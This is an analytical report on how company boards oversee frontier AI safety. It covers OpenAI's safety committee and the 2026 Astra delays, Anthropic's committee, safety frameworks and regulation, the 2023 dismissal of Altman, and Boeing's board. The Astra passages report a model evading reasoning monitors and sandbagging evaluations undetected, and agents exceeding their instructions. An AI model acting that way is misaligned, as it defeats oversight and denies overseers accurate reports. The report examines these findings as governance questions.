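It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Not For Private Gain describes a contractual right to *approve* the company's actions on safety and security. TechCrunch reported that the committee had the final say on releases, according to a Ukrainian-language article by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Kolter described a milder power when he told the Associated Press, "We can request delays of model releases until certain conditions are met."

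These could be three descriptions of one power, but the difference between approving and halting a release is important. If a release needs the committee's approval, it waits until the members say yes, which gives managers a strong reason to send them whatever they ask for. If the committee can only halt a release, the launch goes ahead unless the members notice a problem, meet and vote to stop it, so a flaw they never hear about won't delay it. OpenAI could show which power the committee has by publishing the contract.

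#### Which decisions the committee covers

The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The restructuring agreements also give the SSC oversight of the company's safety and security processes for both developing and deploying models. It is unclear how far this oversight extends in practice, because OpenAI has not defined what counts as a safety or security decision.

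OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November 18, describes how the company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This would extend the committee's work if it happens at every stage. But "may" commits OpenAI to very little, and someone at the company presumably decides which determinations to refer to them.

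A developer trains many experimental models, most of which never leave the laboratory. If a part-time committee had to approve every model at each stage, it would either delay development or stop reading what it was approving. It would probably work better to require the committee's consent only when a model first gains something dangerous, such as internet access or the ability to change the company's other systems.

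The SSC's remit is already very broad. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire spectrum" of safety and security issues, from help with biological weapons to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. The same few part-time directors oversee risks as different as cyberattacks and a child becoming suicidal after talking to ChatGPT.

### Kolter's testimony

In the autumn of 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever used its power. On May 12, 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

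This is the best available evidence that a board-level body at a frontier AI developer has slowed a release. Kolter was under oath, and his claims were modest. An outsider who counted only formal decisions would miss most of the committee's influence, as with the Israeli boards whose minutes Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read.

It is hard to say much more without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what changed as a result. Two formal requests would be a lot out of ten releases but very few out of fifty. A request that delays a release by a weekend is also quite different from one that loses the company a three-month lead over a competitor.

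The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, in which case a chair who wants a longer delay can expect to get it. It may also mean that the committee has asked only for things that managers were willing to give. Kolter's answer would be the same in either case. A delay that the chief executive openly opposed would test the committee's authority, but there is no public record of one since the committee took its present form.

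Requests for data also delay a release only if managers hold the launch until they have answered. They must do so if the committee has to approve the release. If the committee can only halt a release, a manager could promise the data and launch before providing it, unless the committee also formally requests a halt.

### Astra and the delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in the second half of 2026, mostly because of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model when it came out, and a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's public statements do not support the idea that the SSC caused these slowdowns.

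| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason and decision-maker, on its own account |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | The company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and its Preparedness Framework required safeguards |
| August 18 | Announced new safeguards and slower model training | The company was responding to the Hugging Face incident and the early findings on Astra |
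| September 1 to 3 | Classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, then released it | The company judged its strengthened protections sufficient |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, and the company wanted more safeguards |
| September 28 | Delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* treated the August slowdown as OpenAI's own choice. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the company's new safeguards as a response to two developments that had shown growing risks.

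When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. In these accounts, OpenAI's managers paused the release on their own initiative.

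The committee may still have influenced the delay. Its members might have asked for the pause privately, or managers might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back because they expected Kolter and Christiano to refuse it, much as Jiang and colleagues suspect managers in China of doing. But outsiders would see the same thing if the managers were cautious and the committee was passive. Until there is evidence that the committee played a part, the credit for these delays belongs to management.

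#### What the committee had to judge in September

The release of Astra is more awkward for the SSC than the delays. If TechCrunch is right that the committee has the final say, it must have accepted the release or at least let it pass. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, has seven points about the launch but doesn't mention the committee.

A careful committee would have had to weigh the overview's favorable findings against its unfavorable ones. OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, harder to trick into misbehaving, and more likely to stay within the limits set for it. But it also reported that Astra was harder to monitor, because it had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation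 on purpose, it could do so undetected.

These findings are in tension because some of the evidence that Astra is well behaved comes from watching it, and that evidence is less reliable if the model can hide its reasoning. OpenAI fairly points out that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools. On this evidence, a reasonable director could have approved the release or asked for a month of work on ways to check the model's goals that don't depend on reading its reasoning. OpenAI says it needs to develop such methods.

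The members also had no finished standard for judging the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because the company had intended to add them before any model reached it. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and considered OpenAI's protections improvised. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the Critical level required stronger safeguards, but it published this two days before the launch. A committee's job is much easier if it agrees on the conditions for release months ahead, before anyone knows the test results or how badly the company will want to ship.

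Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents by September 11, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his views. He may have good reasons for silence, since he knows things that would help an attacker. But he could disclose whether the committee voted on Astra and whether it attached conditions without helping one. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to include such information in its annual report on the mission. It has also asked whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

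### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's October 2026 filing showed that its board also has a safety and risk committee. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, according to Reuters. Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, as Anthropic noted when he joined. Both are from outside the company, and Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment implies that its Long-Term Benefit Trust chose them both.

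No charter for the committee appears to be public, so its powers are unknown. It might be able to block a model, or it might only receive reports and advise the full board.

Its small size makes this question even more important than at OpenAI. Under Delaware's default rule, a committee of two needs both members present for a quorum and both votes to decide anything. One cautious director could therefore stop a release by withholding his vote if releases require the committee's approval, but he would need the other member's agreement if the committee has to vote for a halt.

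A two-member committee also leaves little room for absence or disagreement. If a crisis at Novartis keeps the other member away in the week of a launch, Liddell cannot hold a valid meeting alone. Liddell's experience suits questions such as whether a control works as managers claim, but neither man has done AI research. A third member who could interpret the technical evidence would make the committee considerably stronger.

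#### Does Anthropic's board decide on releases at all?

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any "explicit mandate" in the prospectus for the company to defer to its board on releases. Without such a mandate, the directors can still insist on deciding, but the decision doesn't come to them automatically.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the board a modest role in releases. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release a model, and had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. Directors could then object, but only if they acted quickly. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control it.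 It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

That argument may be right, but the new policy makes the committee's job harder. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether the company had met a condition for continuing. Now she may also have to judge how careful Anthropic's competitors are. She knows much less about that, and managers can nearly always find some reason in what competitors are doing to continue.

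#### How firmly the committee stands

Anthropic's listing has also made clearer how founders and shareholders could respond if the trust's directors insisted on a delay. They can dissolve the trust with the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagined a dispute over whether to delay a model by a couple of months for extra tests, in which founders and employees "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

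This partly confirms Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but doing so would be hard. Any one founder can block the move, so Dario Amodei would need all six of his co-founders to agree that the trustees were wrong. A listed company also takes weeks to arrange a shareholder vote, and a short delay would be nearly over by then. The threat of being overruled would matter more in a long dispute, or if trustees gave way early to avoid one.

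NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average. If news of a delay lowered the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper. Many employees joined Anthropic because they care about safety, and some would no doubt support the delay. Narasimhan and Liddell might still feel isolated if they recommended one.

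### Committees at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The large technology companies tend to assign AI oversight to existing board committees with other duties. Microsoft gave it to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, according to the company's 2024 report on responsible AI. Alphabet has an Audit and Compliance Committee and Meta has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, both of which review major company risks in general. None of these companies, nor SpaceX, is known to have a board committee with a specific power to halt an AI model.

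An audit committee has some advantages in overseeing safety. It meets often, it has a direct line to internal auditors, and its members are used to asking for proof when they are told that everything is fine. But it also has to approve accounts by a fixed date every quarter, and there is no such deadline for asking whether a model could deceive its testers. If both need attention in the same week, the committee will probably put the accounts first.

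### What developers' safety frameworks promise

Most frontier AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve of these in December 2025. They wrote 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, weighted them, and scored every framework on each one. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and a reason.

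The totals were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
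| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The governance row, the one that concerns boards, covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. Its gap between the median and the ceiling is 55 percentage points, far wider than in the other rows. One explanation is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while nobody yet knows how to do some parts of risk analysis for AI. If so, governance is the easiest part to improve, and most developers have not done so.

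The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. Ellul and Yerramilli's index gave most of its weight to the risk officer's position, so the typical AI developer's framework lacked what seemed to distinguish the safer banks.

The researchers also found that companies kept a lot of discretion. The companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A safety committee that wanted to hold managers to such a framework would have very few firm commitments to cite.

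These scores measure whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company may also do more or less than it writes down. OpenAI's outdated framework, for example, leaves out the SSC's powers, so anyone who read only that document would miss the strongest known board-level check at any developer.

The study also predates Anthropic's current policy, and Anthropic didn't disclose its safety and risk committee until ten months after the study came out. Anthropic's 34% is therefore a score for a policy it has since rewritten and a board structure that outsiders had not seen.

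### What governments ask of boards

Governments have begun to ask for board-level oversight of AI, though mostly indirectly. The European Union comes closest to asking for a committee. Its AI Act binds companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories promise to allocate responsibility for serious risks clearly, which they can do by giving oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way, and can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it fails.

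California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover internal governance, but each company can choose what that consists of. Developers must also let employees report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is the only duty in the law that names directors, and it excludes anyone accused in a report. Managers therefore can't lawfully keep the reports from the whole board, though an individual director may not learn of every warning this way.

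The penalties under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation and note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the legal site Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like the California law, it relies mainly on published frameworks, and it doesn't appear to require a board committee.

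The White House has asked for a board committee more directly. On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has already had some effect, since OpenAI presented its four embedded assessors as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but he suspects OpenAI prefers the accord because Altman had earlier promised assessors much wider access.

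| Source | What it asks for at board level | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general agreements | A nonprofit committee that can halt releases | Yes, on OpenAI only |
| EU AI Act | Risk management for the most capable models, with no set board structure | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Clear oversight, for example by a board committee | Voluntary to sign, but a recognised way to comply with the Act |
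| California's SB 53 | Quarterly sharing of employees' safety reports with directors | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No known committee requirement | Yes, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | A board committee, internal controls and an outside auditor | No |

Binding rules can also lead companies to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level in certain fields, and it applies to models that only OpenAI's staff use. The newer one omits the commitment to stop development and applies largely to models that outsiders use.

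OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer policy. Those penalties don't cover promises that appear only in the older policy, so the SSC is mainly responsible for holding the company to them. The committee could do this by halting a release over any departure from the older policy until managers have explained it.

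## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a much stronger step than a committee halting a release. He returned to the job within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The episode is the fullest public test so far of an AI developer's board using its strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive.

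Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused Altman of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose. Directors and executives testified under oath, and the court unsealed their depositions and messages. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so no court has decided whether Altman misled his board. Many of the witnesses also had reasons to favour one side.

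### The six directors

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, already controlled the company in 2023. Musk's complaint, reprinted in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, lists the six members of the nonprofit's board. The table counts prior board seats the same way as the earlier table of OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors.

| Director | Background | Prior company boards | Voted to dismiss Altman |
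|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and co-founder | Reddit | No |
| Greg Brockman | President and co-founder; chaired the board | – | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and co-founder | – | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Asana | Yes |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | – | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur; on this board since 2018 | – | Yes |

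Three other directors, Shivon Zilis, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023. Press reports at the time described a deadlock over who should replace them, so the seats stayed empty.

Vacancies on the board made the removal possible. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had three of the six votes and needed Sutskever's for a majority. If two directors loyal to Altman had joined, the board would have had eight members and those four votes would only have tied. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

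Toner's seat was also in doubt. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper arguing that ChatGPT's release had pushed Google and others to rush out their own products. Altman said the paper had harmed the company and sought support to remove her, according to Inc.'s *OpenAI Ex-Board Member Speaks–Barely–About Altman Firing*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Sutskever testified that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported removing her. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, his opponents would have been left with three of the six votes.

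### What the directors say they were not told

Toner gave three examples in a 2024 podcast, as Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* reported:

- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
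- Several times he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

She repeated the ChatGPT story under oath and added that it had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about it, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Zilis was Musk's witness and his lawyers represented her, so she was not neutral. But she had sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal, so she does not seem to have been hostile to him then.

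The ChatGPT example is better documented than the other two but probably less serious. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. The claim about safety processes matters much more for oversight, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from the directors who dismissed the chief executive.

### The 52-page memo

The directors heard about Altman's conduct largely from two people who worked for him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had written to him in September 2022 with complaints, including that constantly changing priorities produced "chaos and churn". A year later she was passing screenshots and stories about him to Sutskever, who took them to the three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked for supporting evidence.

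Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He wrote another memo about Brockman. He sent the memo about Altman only to the outside directors, through an expiring link, because he feared a leak. He later said he had not sent it to Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

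A board needs a way like this to get information without going through the chief executive, but some of the stories that reached the directors had first passed through several people. Part of the memo concerned Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Sutskever heard the story from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He also accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed an internal safety review. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review.

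The memo suggested several people the directors might talk to. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The directors relied on more than the memo. Toner said that two executives brought them serious complaints and documents, and she testified that Murati's conversations with the board had been a significant factor. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial.

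### Five days in November

On November 16 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Altman joined a video call at noon the next day. Sutskever told him the board had fired him and read out a short announcement, according to Znews' *Cuộc họp 15 phút sa thải Sam Altman*. Less than half an hour later, Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat but would remain president. OpenAI published the news almost immediately, and Brockman quit.

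According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop. The announcement of his removal said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no example. The directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

By Saturday the directors were less certain. Altman told Murati that they had asked him that morning to come back, according to text messages published in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and he recalled that the others were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. The published evidence about the merger talks is essentially Sutskever's recollection.

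On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, their interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had used her new position to rehire Altman. When the board issued a second statement, which said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, she had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she would not put her name on it.

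Microsoft had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI. Late on Sunday it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there, and Nadella offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Altman suggested to Murati that staff sign a petition saying they would all quit and join Microsoft. More than 750 signed, starting with Murati. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

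By Wednesday the two sides had settled. Altman returned as chief executive, initially without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI, which published only a summary in March 2024. The summary said the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Best of AI's *Review completed, Altman,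 Brockman to continue to lead OpenAI*.

Both sides can cite that finding, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it isn't obliged to. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in good faith, but criticised them for giving Altman no chance to respond and for not foreseeing that his dismissal would destabilise the company.

The finding on safety is narrower than it looks, because the directors could lose trust in Altman without thinking that any particular product was dangerous. Toner complained that they couldn't believe what he told them, including about safety processes.

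Outsiders cannot check the review's conclusions. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but they owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman, and finding that he should be removed would have undone that deal. Publishing the full report could settle more of the dispute than any further interview is likely to.

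### Was the board misled?

The directors said they removed Altman because he had withheld or distorted information for years, until they could no longer do their job. A board that can't believe its chief executive can't judge whether a model is safe to release, and it doesn't need to catch him in one major lie before it acts. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid witness for Musk's side, said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely says none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts.

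Murati is perhaps the most persuasive witness for this view, because she wanted Altman back but still testified that he was sometimes deceptive. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she described him telling one person one thing and another the opposite. But she called her concerns "completely management related", which is a much weaker claim than that he hid dangers from the board.

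Altman refused to concede in court that the directors had fired him for lying. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, Piedmont Exedra reported, and called it an "incredible betrayal". The testimony shows fairly well that the directors did not hear about important matters in time, but it can't show what Altman intended.

Experienced directors would probably have acted earlier and on a smaller scale. After the ChatGPT launch, they could have passed a resolution that required a week's notice of any public release and asked every director to declare financial interests in writing once a year. If Altman was merely careless, these rules would have fixed a good deal of the problem. If he was deceiving the board, his next omission would have broken a written rule, and the directors could have shown staff and investors a specific violation. According to Zilis, the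 board did complain about ChatGPT, but a complaint left much less of a record than a rule would have.

### Was the board too inexperienced?

Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was answering OpenAI's lawyer, still owned a stake in the company, and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, all of which may have influenced his testimony. But he was also criticising himself, since he was one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman.

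His account of the preparations supports him. The directors had a long list of potential witnesses, but nobody seems to have asked whether to interview them. Sutskever expected that staff would not "feel strongly either way". The directors also chose Murati as interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her own team how much her conversations with the board had mattered, and that she was waiting to see which side would prevail without realising that her own position would decide it.

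The directors had a reason to hurry. They believed that Altman would break up their majority if he learned of their plan to remove him, and he had just been trying to remove one of them. If, for example, each person they interviewed had a 10% chance of telling him, the chance that he had heard after five interviews would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A thorough investigation might have ended the attempt to remove him before it produced any findings.

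More experienced directors would have known a way around this problem. They could have voted to put Altman on paid leave for six weeks while an outside law firm interviewed the witnesses and let him answer. He could no longer have stopped the inquiry by finding out about it, and staff would have had less reason to quit over a decision that was not final. He might still have treated the leave as a dismissal and gone to Microsoft.

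It is less certain that experienced directors would have explained the dismissal more fully. Lawyers often advise boards to say little about a dismissal, and a detailed statement would have exposed Murati and Sutskever as sources. But an experienced director would probably have asked Murati before the vote whether she would tell the staff in person on Friday afternoon what she had told the board. Failing to ask her seems the easiest of the board's mistakes to have avoided. If she had been asked and said no, the directors would have known that they had neither a successor nor an explanation.

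Experience alone doesn't guarantee such questions. D'Angelo had sat on another company's board, and he voted for the dismissal with the others.

### Could any board have made the dismissal stick?

A third view is that the decision would have failed even with better preparation, because the directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the company running without him. OpenAI's most valuable asset was its staff, who could leave. Microsoft, which supplied the money and computing power, could hire them all within days. Altman wrote to Murati that if OpenAI's directors did not give way, he and the staff would still have "a new thing and the compute and the ip". Zilis recalled that Nadella had described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them".

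In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this was inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity need not preserve a company that no longer does so. But the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could stop them. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which letting the company be destroyed would serve the mission, but he was sure that these were not among them.

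The petition does not show how many employees trusted Altman. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. If 40% of the staff were certain to follow Altman, the others had to choose between a badly weakened OpenAI and a job alongside their former colleagues. Many might have signed even if they agreed with the directors, and each signature would have made the choice look clearer to the next person.

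For the same reason, the outcome may have depended a good deal on the first two days. The petition's signers objected to "the process" by which the board had dismissed Altman, and Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust. If she had spoken for the directors on Friday, and they had given two or three documented examples, fewer people might have been certain to leave, and Campbell's reasoning would have been weaker. But Altman was working hard to return. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, he told the New Yorker that he had spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. Microsoft would also have wanted him whatever the directors said.

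The directors' legal authority, as they used it, was not enough to keep the chief executive from returning. Whether more capable directors could have succeeded with the same authority is a matter of judgment. A well-prepared dismissal would have had a real chance of lasting, though probably not a good one, because Microsoft's offer would still have stood.

The four directors' inexperience made them bad at dismissing a chief executive, and it may also partly explain why they attempted it. More experienced directors might have reached the same estimate in advance and left Altman in place. They might also have feared being shunned on their other boards, a risk that hardly applied to Toner and McCauley.

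### The price of acting

The four directors fared differently afterwards. D'Angelo kept his seat, helped negotiate the settlement, and still sits on both of OpenAI's boards. Sutskever lost his seat and left OpenAI in 2024. His vested shares were worth $4 billion at the time of the vote, according to TechYes (2026), although he testified that he had not been worried about losing them. Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Her career did not suffer in any obvious way, and she now runs the Georgetown research centre where she worked while she was on OpenAI's board.

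Safety oversight may have suffered most from the change of directors. Campbell was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Taylor, Summers and the members who joined in March 2024 knew far more than their predecessors about running large organisations, but the board had no outside AI researcher until Zico Kolter joined later that year.

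Other companies seem to have concluded that a board should not be able to surprise everyone. Within weeks, an Anthropic spokesperson stressed that the company's trust "could not remove the CEO", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, said stability was key.

A later director at OpenAI has to assume that Altman would survive another vote like the one in 2023, and Altman can assume the same. This weakens any threat to dismiss him, even an unspoken one, and makes the board's smaller powers more valuable. In November 2023 the directors resorted to dismissal, with no public record of having tried a lesser measure. A committee that can ask for a delay, as Kolter says his has done twice, gives a director who only partly trusts the chief executive a way to act that she can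 use more than once.

Before acting, a director who still concludes that the chief executive must go would need firsthand evidence, a successor who will defend the decision in public, an explanation she can publish within the hour, and some idea of what the largest supplier will do. Arranging each of these means telling more people, so she also needs a majority that will hold if the news gets out.

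In November 2026 the interviewer Nilay Patel asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again. According to Infobae, she answered "Of course" and said the four directors had known it would be painful. She also argued that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, the situation is already bad. In her first interview after the dismissal, in December 2023, she had declined to answer the broader question of whether she would have done anything differently.

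## What board failures in other high-risk industries show

OpenAI's directors acted against Sam Altman in 2023 before any accident. In older industries, boards have more often learned of a hazard after it killed people, and courts and investigators then searched company files to find out what the directors had known. Boeing's 737 MAX and BP's Texas City refinery are two examples. In a third case, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident in 2002.

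### Boeing's board before the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new flight-control software reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Some of Boeing's directors knew about aircraft. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, had trained as an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Other directors came from health insurance, energy, the military and politics.

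Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing in their oversight duty, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recounts that she found the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. Managers told the directors about safety only when they saw a reason to. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until 25 days later, and attendance was optional.

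Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737 MAX, asked his superiors in June 2018 to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing had no system for reporting such warnings to the board, so whether the directors heard his depended on the managers he had complained to.

Zurn's 2021 opinion is not a finding of fact because, as in the Blue Bell case, the court had to accept the shareholders' allegations at that stage. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), a law firm's commentary, points out that the opinion depended on what the directors did "or at least did not document doing". Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if Boeing's documents contained no evidence to clear the directors, none existed. A director who phoned an engineer every week without taking notes would have looked as passive as one who never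 called. The parties settled before a trial could test any of this.

### The settlement and the board it produced

Boeing received $237.5 million from the settlement, less the lawyers' fees. The money came from the insurers of the directors and top executives, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*, so the directors themselves paid nothing.

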